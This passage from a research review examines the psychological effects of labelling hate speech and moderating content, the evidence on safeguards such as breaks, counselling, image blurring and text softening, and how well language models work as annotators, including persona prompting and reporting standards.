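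## Psychological effects of the work and the support offered

Reading hateful text lowers people's mood at least briefly, and many annotators say it affects them more than other labelling does. Researchers don't know whether it causes lasting harm. No interview or clinical study of hate speech annotators appears to exist, so most claims about lasting effects rely on studies of content moderators. Many teams offer annotators some support, but the evidence that any of it works is weak.

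### What annotators have reported

Al Emadi and Zaghouani's *Emotional Toll and Coping Strategies* is a literature review and contains no new data on annotators. They conclude in the abstract that prolonged exposure to hate speech affects annotators and researchers mentally and physically. They expect annotators to suffer symptoms such as intrusive thoughts, constant alertness and avoidance of reminders, because other researchers have found these in moderators and in therapists who treat trauma. Most of the coping strategies they recommend are addressed to technology companies. They read a lot of hate speech themselves while building Arabic datasets and call this challenging, but describe no symptoms of their own.

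The symptoms they list are typical of secondary traumatic stress, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* points out that the standard American diagnostic manual includes repeated indirect exposure among the possible causes of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The exposure must involve actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence. A post that celebrates a massacre might qualify, but most insults would not. Annotators could therefore be quite distressed by their work without meeting the definition of PTSD.

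The most direct figures come from *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), in which people rated the toxicity of text. The researchers asked the raters, after their first 100 ratings and then roughly every two and three-quarter hours, whether the task harmed their wellbeing more than similar work without negative language. In response, 30.2% said "much more", 32.1% said "a bit more", 26.4% said about the same, and 11.3% said less. These percentages fit a group of 53 people, or a multiple of 53.

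The figures probably overstate the typical effect, because the researchers counted each person's most negative answer. Someone who answered "the same" five times and "much more" once would count as "much more". But the figures may also miss people who found the material unbearable and left before the first question. Respondents were comparing the task with other tasks, so their answers do not measure how bad they felt.

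In two pilots for *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), 20 and 100 people tried to provoke a chatbot into breaking its rules, and none gave a negative answer to a similar question. Seven said the task affected them as much as other tasks did, and seven said it affected them less. All the others said they had seen no harmful language, so the pilots provide very little evidence about people who read it for hours.

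### Distress among content moderators

Moderators have answered standard psychological questionnaires, which makes their results easier to interpret. For *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (2025), Ruth Spence and Jeffrey DeMarco surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company that serves the entertainment industry. Most respondents were men, most lived in Asia, and they had been in the job for 21 months on average.

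The survey repeated earlier research by Spence's team, which had used anonymous online samples. People with severe symptoms may have been especially keen to answer an open survey like that, and the team could not know how many moderators had ignored it.

| | Earlier online research | 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate to severe distress | 34.6% | 24.4% |
| Score associated with clinical depression | 47.6% | 33.8% |
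| Low wellbeing | 27.4% | 28.8% |

Distress was lower in the 2025 survey but still high. The moderators averaged 10.7 on a distress scale from 0 to 40, compared with 4.7 in a sample of the general population. In an earlier study of students, who are closer to the moderators in age, 17.2% had moderate to severe distress.

*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, 2025) reports that 93.1% of 188 moderators surveyed by Spence and colleagues had moderate to severe distress. Spence and DeMarco give 34.6% in their own account of the earlier research, and this figure is more likely to be right.

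Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher for distress, and nearly nine points higher on a 17-item scale of secondary trauma, than those who saw it weekly or monthly. Spence and DeMarco call this a dose–response effect, meaning that symptoms increase with exposure. But moderators who saw such content weekly or monthly scored almost the same as those who saw it less often, so the pattern looks more like a jump at daily exposure than a steady rise.

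The link may also run partly in the other direction. Moderators reported how often they saw content *they found distressing*, and someone who is already anxious or exhausted will probably find more of it distressing. The survey also did not include the company's other employees, whose answers might have shown how much distress came from the job in general. Of the 89 moderators who had moved from customer support, half said their wellbeing had improved.

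The new part of the survey was a questionnaire on coping styles. Moderators who dealt with problems directly, for example by planning what to do, had less distress and secondary trauma, while those who relied on avoidance, such as denial or substance use, had more. The paper is inconsistent about coping aimed at easing one's feelings, which it links to lower distress in one passage and higher distress in others. The first two results do not prove that coping style protects moderators, since severe distress can itself make planning difficult.

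Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues (2024), in *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation*, describe a case of PTSD in a moderator whose traumatic exposure came through the job. A single case can't show how often such harm happens.

### What carries over to annotators

Moderators often review images and video, while annotators of hate speech mostly read text, which may be easier to bear. Pendse and colleagues describe an experiment in which people gave simulated electric shocks to a virtual character. Participants who communicated with her only by text still showed physical signs of stress, but less than those who could see and hear her. The experiment concerned inflicting harm rather than reading about it, so it is only weak evidence about annotation. Text can also be upsetting without being graphic, as when a post calls the reader's own community vermin.

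Most annotators also work for less time than moderators. The four annotators of *Directed Social Regard* worked for about 160 hours each, about a month's work for a full-time moderator. Many crowd workers spend less than an hour on a dataset. But annotators may see more abuse per hour, because researchers deliberately collect it. About a third of the posts in a typical dataset are abusive, whereas two-fifths of the moderators in the 2025 survey encountered distressing content less than once a month or never.

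Annotators' control over their work depends heavily on who employs them. A student volunteer can usually skip a post or stop for the day. Moderators may have less than 30 seconds for each decision and an accuracy target of 98%, and annotators at outsourcing firms can face similar quotas. Studies of moderators are therefore a better guide to these annotators than to those at universities. But outsourcing firms rarely let outsiders study their staff, so the annotators most likely to resemble moderators are the hardest to study directly.

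Annotators who belong to the group under attack probably find the work harder, but neither the 2025 survey nor the toxicity ratings measured this. The question matters especially for projects that recruit from that group, such as *ALTO*, which employed only women to label online abuse that mostly targets women and girls.

Some annotators write hateful text as well as read it, as annotators did for the 2021 emoji dataset. Their work resembles red-teaming, in which people try to make an AI system produce harmful output so that its developers can fix it. Pendse and colleagues argue that red-teaming has risks of its own, because testers may have to think and write like a white supremacist. They cite interviews in which testers reported guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts, though participants in a study by the AI company Anthropic felt positive about the task.

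Pendse and colleagues looked for safeguards in other professions, including acting, but collected no new data. Actors who play disturbing characters sometimes "de-role" afterwards by doing something to separate themselves from the part. A red-teamer could similarly use a separate computer profile for the work, then talk with colleagues about how it felt. Annotators who invent hateful posts could do the same with little effort or expense, but none of the research that Pendse and colleagues describe tests whether it would help them.

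### Warnings and the right to stop

A warning lets people refuse the work or prepare for it. *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)* (2026) warned its annotators that the song lyrics might be violent or sexually degrading. *Directed Social Regard* obtained ethics approval because of the possible risk to mental health, and required a signed consent form.

General warnings can be too vague to be useful. People who agree to read "offensive content" may expect swearing and then find detailed threats of rape. For *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), nine undergraduates who volunteered to label text discussed the material in detail at an orientation session before deciding whether to continue. For one of the tasks in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, raters could read a conversation before deciding whether to rate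 it, so they knew what it contained but had already been exposed to it.

Warnings evidently do not prevent a drop in mood. In two recent experiments on moderation, both described below, participants felt worse afterwards even though the researchers had warned them about the content and told them that they could withdraw. Neither experiment included an unwarned group, so participants might have felt even worse without the warning. In any case, warnings are justified mainly on ethical grounds, because people have a right to know what they are agreeing to.

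The right to stop limits the harm annotators may suffer on a bad day, and it is most useful when they lose nothing by stopping. A crowd worker paid only for completed tasks may lose the money for everything she has labelled so far, and a student may worry about disappointing a supervisor who marks her work. Teams can reduce both pressures by paying for partial work and letting annotators withdraw without giving a reason. A button for skipping a single post is also useful, since someone may be able to cope with everything except, for example, jokes about a disaster that killed a relative.

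### Daily limits, breaks and rotation

The best-known limit on annotators' working hours comes from 2019 guidance by Vidgen and colleagues, which *NLP for Counterspeech against Hate* (2024) summarises. They suggest that annotators work no more than three hours a day, take regular breaks and have several meetings where problems can emerge. They also suggest that researchers explain the social purpose of the work. *NLP for Counterspeech against Hate* calls such precautions "enough to safeguard the annotators' mental health", which is much too confident given how little anyone has measured their effects.

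Research teams have set very different limits on annotators' workloads. An annotator who spends 20 seconds on each post can label 540 posts in three hours. *STEMTOX* (2025), a dataset of toxic memes, gave annotators only 50 samples a day. *Short is the Road that Leads from Fear to Hate* (2021), a study of messages that spread fear of Muslims in Indian WhatsApp groups, gave them batches of up to 500 posts. They had ample time and were advised not to finish a batch in one sitting. Assuming a five-day week, the *Directed Social Regard* workers averaged about four hours a day, including some time in group discussions.

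A daily limit on exposure is sensible, but the evidence doesn't support any particular number of hours. Spence and DeMarco found the most distress among moderators who were exposed daily, which a three-hour limit would still allow. If frequency matters more than hours, two longer sessions a week might be better than a short one every day. Their survey can't show which is better because it did not record hours of exposure.

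What people do in their breaks may matter too. In one experiment, people who labelled videos of car accidents felt less negative after watching pleasant videos in their breaks, such as landscapes and baby animals. In another, with a task much closer to hate speech annotation, cute and relaxing pictures did not help people moderating text about racism, sexism and threats.

Rotation can mean alternating between hateful and harmless material, or sharing the worst posts among more people. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) recommends the second approach, along with daily limits, a way to opt out and mental health resources. Pendse and colleagues recommend giving red-teamers varied projects, based on similar advice for social workers.

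Sharing the work among more annotators reduces the total harm only if harm grows faster than exposure. A team with 10,000 hateful posts could give 5,000 each to two annotators or 1,000 each to ten. If every post does the same small amount of damage, the total is the same either way, but ten people are harmed instead of two. If people recover easily from small amounts of exposure but not from large ones, using ten annotators is much safer. The jump in symptoms among moderators with daily exposure is consistent with the second possibility, and sharing is fairer in either case. Sharing is difficult when only a few people know the dialect or belong to the group whose judgement the team wants.

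### Check-ins and talking to colleagues

Regular check-ins give annotators a chance to report problems. Annotators for *STEMTOX* had a 15-minute wellbeing session every day, with activities suggested by the World Health Organization. The WhatsApp team met its annotators regularly to make sure the work was not affecting their mental health.

Annotators may hide their distress from the person who decides whether to keep employing them. About three in ten moderators in the 2025 survey were at least somewhat concerned about the confidentiality of their company's wellbeing service, and these moderators had more distress and secondary trauma. The survey doesn't show whether the concern or the symptoms came first. A team would still be wise to let annotators talk to someone outside the project or answer a short anonymous question after each session. Written questions also suit crowdsourcing, where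 regular meetings are hard to arrange.

Moderators may find colleagues easier to talk to than managers. For *Content Moderators’ Strategies for Coping with the Stress of Moderating Content Online*, Spence, Harrison and colleagues interviewed 11 moderators who had seen child sexual abuse material at work. The moderators emphasised social support, especially from colleagues. Pendse and colleagues report that, in a separate survey by Spence's team, moderators who talked to colleagues had significantly lower distress, but those who used mental health services did not.

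This does not prove that talking to colleagues reduces distress, because people who feel well may find it easier to be sociable, and a workplace where staff have time to talk may be better in other ways. Still, it is cheap and has little obvious risk, provided that colleagues don't describe disturbing posts to people who haven't seen them. Small teams can label at the same time and talk afterwards. Crowd workers usually have no colleagues on a project, so researchers would have to create a forum for them. Confidentiality agreements can also be an obstacle, but Pendse and colleagues suggest that workers may be able to discuss their feelings even when they can't discuss the content.

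### Counselling

Al Emadi and Zaghouani recommend counselling and regular psychological assessments. Spence, in *The psychological impacts of content moderation on content moderators*, also recommends teaching moderators about trauma, as employers in comparable professions do. Yet surveys have found little or no difference in distress between moderators who use wellbeing services and those who don't.

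Counselling may help moderators even if a survey finds no association between its use and distress, because those who seek it may be more distressed to begin with. Suppose 50 moderators with a distress score of 18 seek counselling, which lowers their scores by six points, while another 50 with a score of 12 see no need for it. A survey taken afterwards would find an average of 12 in both groups, although counselling had helped everyone who used it. Even a service that worked well could appear harmful if its users remained more distressed than the moderators who had not sought help.

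The 2025 survey was slightly encouraging. Moderators who used the company's service had significantly lower secondary trauma. Their distress was not significantly lower, but the result was close to the conventional threshold (*p* ≈ 0.07, calculated from the published statistics). The analysis combined frequent and occasional users of the service. About 40% of all respondents thought the service had improved their mental health, and 61% said it made them feel heard or valued.

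To find out whether counselling works, researchers would have to assign it at random or at least measure the same people before and after. The largest study that followed moderators over time is *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (2025). It evaluated a resilience programme at TaskUs, an outsourcing company. Licensed professionals and trained coaches ran group sessions during paid working time, with exercises on topics such as calming the nervous system and managing self-talk. The researchers surveyed staff between May 2022 and November 2023 and grouped the answers by time in the job:

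| | First survey | Second survey | Third survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 311 | 311 | 131 |
| Average months in the job | 2.2 | 7.8 | 13.6 |
| Secondary traumatic stress (10–50) | 21.1 | 21.5 | 21.2 |
| Burnout (10–50) | 17.5 | 18.7 | 18.0 |
| Satisfaction from helping others (10–50) | 44.9 | 43.7 | 43.6 |
| Resilience (0–40) | 35.5 | 34.8 | 34.9 |
| Perceived stress (0–40) | 12.0 | 13.8 | 15.1 |

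Fewer people answered the questions on perceived stress in the first two surveys (110 and 208).

Secondary traumatic stress, the programme's main target, did not change significantly and stayed in the low range. Burnout rose slightly, while resilience and satisfaction fell slightly. The researchers think the programme probably helped keep trauma symptoms stable, but they acknowledge that they can't prove this because they had no control group.

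Three other features of the study may make the results look better than they are. All six researchers worked for TaskUs, which employed the moderators and ran the programme. The company had selected the moderators with a psychological test designed partly to exclude people at risk of secondary traumatic stress. The first survey came about two months into the job, so it would have missed any harm in the first few weeks.

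Dropout is an equally serious problem. The researchers had no third survey for 180 of the 311 moderators, and they don't know how many of them had left the company. Calculated from the published averages, the initial secondary traumatic stress score of those 180 was 21.8, compared with 20.2 for those who completed the third survey. The results may therefore leave out the people who were doing worst.

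Average perceived stress rose from the "low" range to the "moderate" range. The researchers describe stress as stable because it did not change significantly between consecutive surveys among people who answered both. But nobody answered the stress questions at both the start and the end, so a gradual increase remains possible.

The researchers argue that it would be unethical to deny support to a control group. This is a reasonable objection to withholding help for 18 months, but they could compare two programmes, as they suggest. A company introducing a new programme could also start it at different sites in a random order, a few months apart. Every employee would eventually receive it, and those still waiting would serve as the control group.

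### Blurring images

Blurring an image or showing it in greyscale hides some of the detail that makes it shocking. Facebook offers its moderators both options. They are also relevant to annotators of hateful memes and videos, and have been tested more carefully than most other measures.

In *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026) recruited 309 Americans on Mechanical Turk for a simulated moderation task. Participants judged whether 32 images broke Facebook's rules. Most were disturbing, including images of dead bodies, torture and hate speech. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see all the images unaltered, in greyscale or with a fixed blur. Participants rated their mood and anxiety before and after the task. They then read science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one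 of the images came to mind unprompted.

Neither greyscale nor blurring made a significant difference to mood, anxiety or the number of intrusive memories. People in the blur group said they put a lot of effort into imagining the hidden details, which may explain why blurring did not help.

In a second experiment, 365 people chose which image format to view. About 70% chose unaltered images, and half of these said they wanted to make accurate decisions. People who chose greyscale or blurring did not differ from the others in mood, anxiety or the number of intrusive memories, which averaged about nine in both groups. They found those memories more distressing, probably because sensitive people were more likely to choose the altered formats. Most of them still believed that the format had reduced the images' impact, so asking people whether a safeguard helps is a poor way to test it.

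Earlier research on altering images was more favourable. In a study of real moderators, 76 had more positive feelings after two weeks of greyscale images than after two weeks of unaltered ones, though their negative feelings did not change. Another 37 moderators found blurring frustrating and had fewer positive feelings with it. These moderators knew which images had been altered and may have expected to feel better or worse. In a third study, participants who could adjust the blur on each image with a slider felt more positive than those who saw unblurred images. Lewitzka and colleagues tested only a fixed blur, so letting people adjust the blur on each image may still help.

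### Softening text

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *HateBuffer*, tested an equivalent for text. Eighty Korean speakers, only 11 of whom had moderated before, judged 100 news comments, half of them hateful. A control group read the original comments with the target and the offensive words marked. A second group saw a grey box in place of the target, such as "women". A third group read milder paraphrases of the offensive expressions. The fourth group had both changes but could click to reveal the original words.

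| Group of 20 | Mood before and after (−24 to 24) | Fatigue before and after (−28 to 54) | Severity of the hateful comments (1–5) | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 12.0 → 2.0 | 2.6 → 9.1 | 3.94 | 18 |
| Target hidden | 10.7 → 2.7 | 2.3 → 6.2 | 3.56 | 18 |
| Offensive words softened | 10.4 → 0.2 | 2.8 → 8.4 | 3.66 | 26 |
| Both, with originals available | 10.4 → −0.3 | 3.8 → 10.5 | 3.58 | 25 |

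Mood fell sharply in every group. This is some of the best evidence that hateful text affects people quickly, but boredom may explain part of the fall, because no group read 100 harmless comments for comparison. Participants had also watched a meditation video just before the first measurement, which could have raised their starting scores.

The changes to the text did not significantly affect mood or fatigue, but with 20 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only large effects. Mood and fatigue worsened least in the group with hidden targets, and a bigger study might find a benefit. People who read softened comments also spent about 40% longer with the material.

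As with blurred images, many participants believed that the changes had protected them, including three quarters of those who read softened wording. Some in the control group worried that hateful comments might influence their own opinions. One said she had begun to wonder whether the baseball players under attack had done something wrong. If long exposure shifts annotators' views in this way, it could change their labels as well as harm them, but the experiment was too short to test this.

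Softening comments is much less suitable for annotation than for moderation. Participants rated the altered comments as less hateful, so labels based on them would understate how hateful the originals are. Hiding the target also prevents annotators from identifying whom a comment attacks. A team could safely use altered text to sort posts before labelling, for example to decide which ones to send to annotators who have agreed to read extreme material.

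### Support offered and support used

Dataset papers usually describe support from the team's point of view. *Multilingual HateCheck*, for instance, reports that its team followed published guidelines on wellbeing. *ALTO*'s annotators were trained in how to reduce trauma before they began. These statements are useful, but they don't show whether annotators felt able to take a day off or found the training helpful.

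Workers do not always use the support they are offered. In the 2025 survey, 31% of moderators had never used their company's wellbeing service and only 17% used it often. Attendance at the TaskUs sessions, which took place during paid shifts, was 80–90%. The comparison is rough because group sessions differ from individual help, but paid time probably makes a considerable difference, since annotators paid by the post lose income while they see a counsellor.

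People also have to know that the support exists and be able to reach it, which was one point of dispute between Sama and its workers. Crowd workers may receive only a link. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* describes a notice at the start of the task that explained the purpose of the research and suggested where to seek help for distress. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* asked annotators during the work whether they knew about the resources available to them, which also served as a reminder.

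A team could report how many annotators skipped posts, attended check-ins, used counselling or left early as easily as it reports inter-annotator agreement. Giving only totals for the whole group would keep each person's health private. If the team also asked the same two or three questions about mood and sleep before the project, at the end and a month later, even small projects would begin to show whether distress lasts. Combining the answers from several projects would reveal far more about annotators than another survey of moderators.

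## Language models as annotators

A large language model can label posts from written instructions, without first being trained on thousands of labelled examples. For each post, a research team sends the model a prompt containing the team's definition of hate speech, the post and the permitted answers. For the invented post about an immigrant family, the team might ask whether it expresses hostility to immigrants and allow only "yes" or "no". The team can publish the answers as labels or use them to train a smaller, cheaper detector.

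*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 93 papers on using language models to label data in the social sciences. Of these, 85 recommended the practice, at least under some conditions, but 48 of those 85 disregarded validation.

### Dividing the work between people and models

| Arrangement | Cost | What people still read | Whose judgement the label records |
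|---|---|---|---|
| The model labels alone | Often well under a cent per post | A test sample, if the team checks the labels | The model's, under the team's instructions |
| The model and one person label everything, and a second person settles disagreements | About half the human work of a fully human project | Everything once, and disputed texts twice | Mostly that of the two people |
| People review the model's suggestions | Possibly no saving | Everything | A mixture that is hard to separate afterwards |
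| The model chooses which texts people label | Depends on how many texts it discards | Fewer texts, with more abuse among them | People's, but only for the chosen texts |

In *When Hate Meets Facts*, Ocampo, Caselli and Ceolin (2026) had a researcher and a model both label the same 1,615 claims from a white supremacist forum. They labelled whether each claim was worth fact-checking, not whether it was hateful. A second researcher settled the 754 claims on which the first researcher and the model disagreed, without knowing which label came from the model. This took 2,369 human judgements, compared with 4,918 when three researchers labelled every claim and a fourth settled the remaining disputes.

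The two sets of final labels agreed well (kappa 0.80), but both drew on the same first researcher's work. By the published counts, about 90% of the final labels in the cheaper version matched that researcher's own. The model mainly picked out labels for review.

Showing people the model's answers is riskier. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 annotators identified themes in community conversations. Those who saw suggestions from GPT-4 took 66 to 79 seconds per text on average, compared with 54 seconds for those who did not, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions. They adopted many of the suggestions, which changed the distribution of labels, and the model scored better when tested against those labels. Even if a dataset paper reports that people reviewed every label, they may therefore have approved labels they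 would not have chosen on their own.

### Human and model labels for German TikTok comments

Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, compared human and model labels for hostility to immigrants. They collected comments from the official TikTok accounts of six German political parties and kept 277,902 after cleaning. They then used Llama 3.3, an open model, to select the 25,974 that appeared to concern immigration. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 labelled all of these, and people labelled 5,000.

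People and models answered the same two questions: whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. A comment counted as anti-immigrant if both answers were "yes". In an earlier pilot with a single question, agreement among ten annotators was low (kappa = 0.18). GPT-5.2 labelled 30% of the comments anti-immigrant when given one question and 22% when given two.

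The first filter cost about $6 and removed nine in ten comments before anyone had to read them, but a coded insult that Llama missed would never reach a person. Hakimi and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to check 500 discarded comments and found none about immigration. Even if GPT-5.2 made no mistakes, a sample of that size can't rule out that about 0.6% of the discarded comments, or 1,500, concerned immigration.

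The team recruited eight annotators on Prolific and kept six after a qualification test. Their ages ranged from 19 to 60 and averaged 40. Four were women and two were men; five were white and one was Asian. All lived in Germany. Four were native German speakers, and the other two were native speakers of Portuguese and Japanese. The published profile does not include religion, migration background or political views, all of which could matter for comments about immigrants. In the main round, each annotator received three hours' pay for about 1,100 comments, or just under ten seconds of paid time per comment.

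The researchers tuned and tested the detectors on 1,200 comments, each labelled by three or six people. They used the other 3,800, each labelled by one person, as training data. The annotators often disagreed. In the main round, the strictest annotator labelled 37% of comments anti-immigrant, and the others labelled between 16% and 29%.

The researchers trained four small language models as detectors on each set of labels. They scored them by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for anti-immigrant and other comments:

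| Source of the training labels | Labels | Published cost | Average macro-F1 | False alarms per missed comment | Errors made with over 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3,800 | $316 | 0.73 | 2.1 | 2–14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3,800 | $4 | 0.74 | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 24,774 | $28 | 0.75 | 2.2 | 11–30% |
| Qwen3.5 | 24,774 | About $73 | 0.74 | 3.2 | 21–39% |

A dash means that the figure is not given here. The averages are calculated from the published scores for the four detectors.

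Detectors trained on GPT-5.2 labels performed about as well as those trained on the same number of human labels. Training on the larger set of GPT-5.2 labels improved three of the four detectors and made the other slightly worse. The GPT-5.2 labels were therefore good enough to train on, at least for one narrow question in German.

The published comparison overstates the saving from using a language model. Hakimi and colleagues divided their $416 human budget equally among 5,000 comments, although each test comment needed several annotators. They paid for three rounds of annotation. Dividing the cost of each round by its number of judgements gives about $165 for the training labels and about $250 for the test labels. A team that used GPT-5.2 for the training labels but still paid people to label the test set would save about a third of the total. The saving would be much larger in a bigger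 project, because the test set does not have to grow with the training data.

The average scores do not show how the errors differed. Detectors trained on model labels were more often confident when they were wrong, so a platform that sends only uncertain cases to human reviewers would catch fewer mistakes. GPT-5.2 labelled comments about border control as anti-immigrant 49 percentage points more often than people did, and Qwen3.5 55 points more often. An outside expert who relabelled 120 test comments agreed with the human majority on 88% and with Qwen3.5 on 76%. In 26 of the 29 disagreements with Qwen3.5, the expert did not consider the comment anti-immigrant. The expert's notes suggest that the model often treated restrictive views on immigration policy as contempt for migrants.

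Such errors can change a study's conclusions. Labels from both models showed more hostility under videos from the conservative CDU/CSU than under those from the far-right AfD, but the human labels did not. Baumann and colleagues examined this problem using 18 models and 2,361 hypotheses that a social scientist might test. Labels from the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and labels from small models did so for half. Careful wording of the prompt made little difference.

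### Asking a model to answer as someone else

Researchers use persona prompting to try to obtain the views of different groups from one model. They choose a profile, such as a Black woman aged 23 to 45 with a bachelor's degree, and put it at the start of the prompt. They then tell the model to answer as that person, and add the post and the permitted answers. They repeat this for other profiles. To find out whether it worked, they have to compare the model's answers with labels from real people who fit each profile.

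Giving a model a persona is an attractive option for groups that are scarce in annotator pools. *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (2025) proposes labelling hatred of Muslims with both a Muslim persona and a Catholic one. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) found that personas based on personality types change a model's hate speech labels, but this does not show that the new labels resemble real people's views.

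Giorgi and colleagues used the Measuring Hate Speech corpus to compare a language model, Solar, with human annotators. For each human label, they gave Solar the annotator's traits and asked it to label the same post. They then compared these personas in the same way as they had compared people. The personas' labels differed significantly in 122 of 1,950 combinations of annotator trait and target group. This is 6%, little more than chance would produce, compared with 62% for people.

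In 86 combinations, both the people and the personas showed a significant difference, but the two differences were unrelated in size and direction (correlation −0.02). There were exceptions; for example, both men and male personas were stricter than others about hate against gay people. Three other models gave similarly weak correlations, but all four were small models from 2024 or earlier.

Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, studied sexism in English and Spanish tweets, each labelled by six people. Their abstract attributes 8% of the variation in human labels to demographics, but their own figures don't support this. They estimated a variance of 33.72 for differences between tweets, 5.54 for differences between individual annotators and 0.30 for language. Their type of statistical model also assumes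 a fixed error variance of π²/3, or 3.29, for any yes-or-no answer. The error's share is

3.29 ÷ (33.72 + 5.54 + 0.30 + 3.29) = 7.7%.

The "8%" is therefore the assumed error and does not measure the effect of demographics. The same calculation gives 79% for the tweet and 13% for the individual annotator.

When the researchers gave the models personas, GPT-4o's accuracy went from 76% to 75% in English and from 75% to 77% in Spanish. The accuracy of Llama 3.3, an open model, fell from 66% to 64% in English and from 64% to 58% in Spanish. However, the researchers combined six answers into one label per tweet, so they could not tell whether each persona's answers matched those of the group it represented.

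Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, compared personas with the groups they were meant to represent. They tested 23 open models on three tasks, one of which used Pei and Jurgens' offensiveness ratings. For each of the five possible ratings, they compared the probability the model gave it with the share of the group's annotators who chose it. The similarity score is 1 minus a quarter of the average number of steps ratings would have to move for the two distributions to match. If a group splits evenly between 3 and 4 and the model always chooses 3, half the ratings must move one step, and the score is 1 − 0.5/4, or 0.875.

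For offensiveness, personas made models that had been trained to follow instructions less similar to several groups:

| Persona | How far the real group's average rating differed from everyone's (scale 0–1) | How far the persona moved the model's rating | Change in similarity to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | −0.074 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.035 |
| Woman | +0.003 | +0.039 | −0.035 |

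The loss for Black annotators is as large as if 30% of the model's ratings had moved one step further from theirs. Real women rated comments almost the same as everyone did, but the "woman" persona made the models stricter. The personas seem to have reproduced a stereotype that women and Black people are easily offended. Personas did not work better with larger models. The largest one tested had 70 billion parameters, so the strongest commercial models might do better, but a team would have to show this with real annotators before relying on it.

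### Less harm, or hidden annotators

Hakimi and colleagues cite protection from psychological harm as a reason to use models, and reading hateful text does lower people's mood. In their own project, people made about 8,150 judgements, 4,350 of them for the test set. If models labelled the training data, people would still have to do just over half of the reading. The reduction would be far greater for a dataset of a million posts.

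Some exposure to harmful text also happens before a model is used as an annotator, when people label such text or rate the model's answers for its developer. Workers in Kenya, for example, labelled text for OpenAI's detector. One round of this work can serve many later datasets, so total exposure probably still decreases, but the people exposed may go unmentioned in the papers on those datasets.

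A developer trains a base model on an enormous amount of text, then adjusts it with example answers and often with people's ratings. Critics can reasonably argue that the people who supply these are a hidden pool of annotators. If they share a blind spot, the model may repeat it in every dataset it labels. One model's tendencies affect all the labels, whereas a strict or careless annotator in a team of six affects only some of them.

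There is good evidence that model labels resemble some people's judgements more than others'. Without personas, the instruction-trained models that Occhipinti and colleagues tested were closer to white annotators than to Black or Asian ones, and closest to people with a college degree. It is much less clear that this bias comes from the hidden annotators who supplied the example answers and ratings for instruction training. The average gap between the models' similarity to white annotators and their similarity to Black annotators was 0.089 in base models and 0.047 after instruction training, so the bias existed before that training and probably comes partly from the text the models first learned from.

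Instruction training did shift most models from resembling the oldest annotators to resembling the youngest, and personas went from helping every group to harming some. The researchers did not study who had supplied the feedback, so these changes could reflect those people, the developer's rules or the training method.

The objection therefore matters most when a dataset is meant to record what a particular group finds hateful. Neither an unprompted model nor one given a persona can supply that group's judgment. Model labels are easier to defend when a team has a precise rule and tests the model against people who apply the same rule. Even then, a model can follow clear instructions poorly on one subject, as happened with the border-control comments.

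### What a paper should report about model labels

Naming the model is about as informative as writing that "crowd workers" labelled the data. A paper would need to report at least the following to be as useful as one that describes its human annotators:

| What readers need to know | For human labels | For model labels |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what labelled | Number, background and languages of annotators | Exact model version, date and settings |
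| Instructions | Full guidelines | Full prompt, any persona, and the other prompts and models tried |
| Choice of texts | Search terms or sources | The same, plus any texts a model removed |
| Reliability | Agreement between annotators | Agreement with people, in total and by target group, and between repeated runs |
| Who checked | Background of any reviewer | Number, background, languages, pay and support of the people who checked |
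| Earlier influences | Training of the annotators | What the developer has published about the people who supplied feedback, if anything |

Reporting checklists in other fields already cover much of this. *Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking* (2025) includes a completed medical checklist that covers prompts, settings and comparisons with people. *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (2026) includes one that also covers the number of annotators and their experience. Baumann and colleagues want researchers to commit publicly to a model and prompt in advance and to report every combination they tried, because researchers could otherwise keep only the one that gives the result they want.

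The version matters because a developer can change a model without changing its familiar name. Schroeder and colleagues identify their model as "gpt-4-1106-preview", which is more precise than "GPT-4". *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends relabelling a fixed set of texts whenever the version changes, to detect drift.

People who check a model should label the texts before they see its answers, because otherwise they may adopt the model's labels. They also need enough texts about each target group. If a model agrees with people on 90 of 100 randomly chosen posts, the margin of error is about six percentage points. If only ten of those posts attack Muslims and the model agrees on nine, the margin for that group is roughly 19 points, which is too wide to determine whether the model recognises hatred of Muslims.
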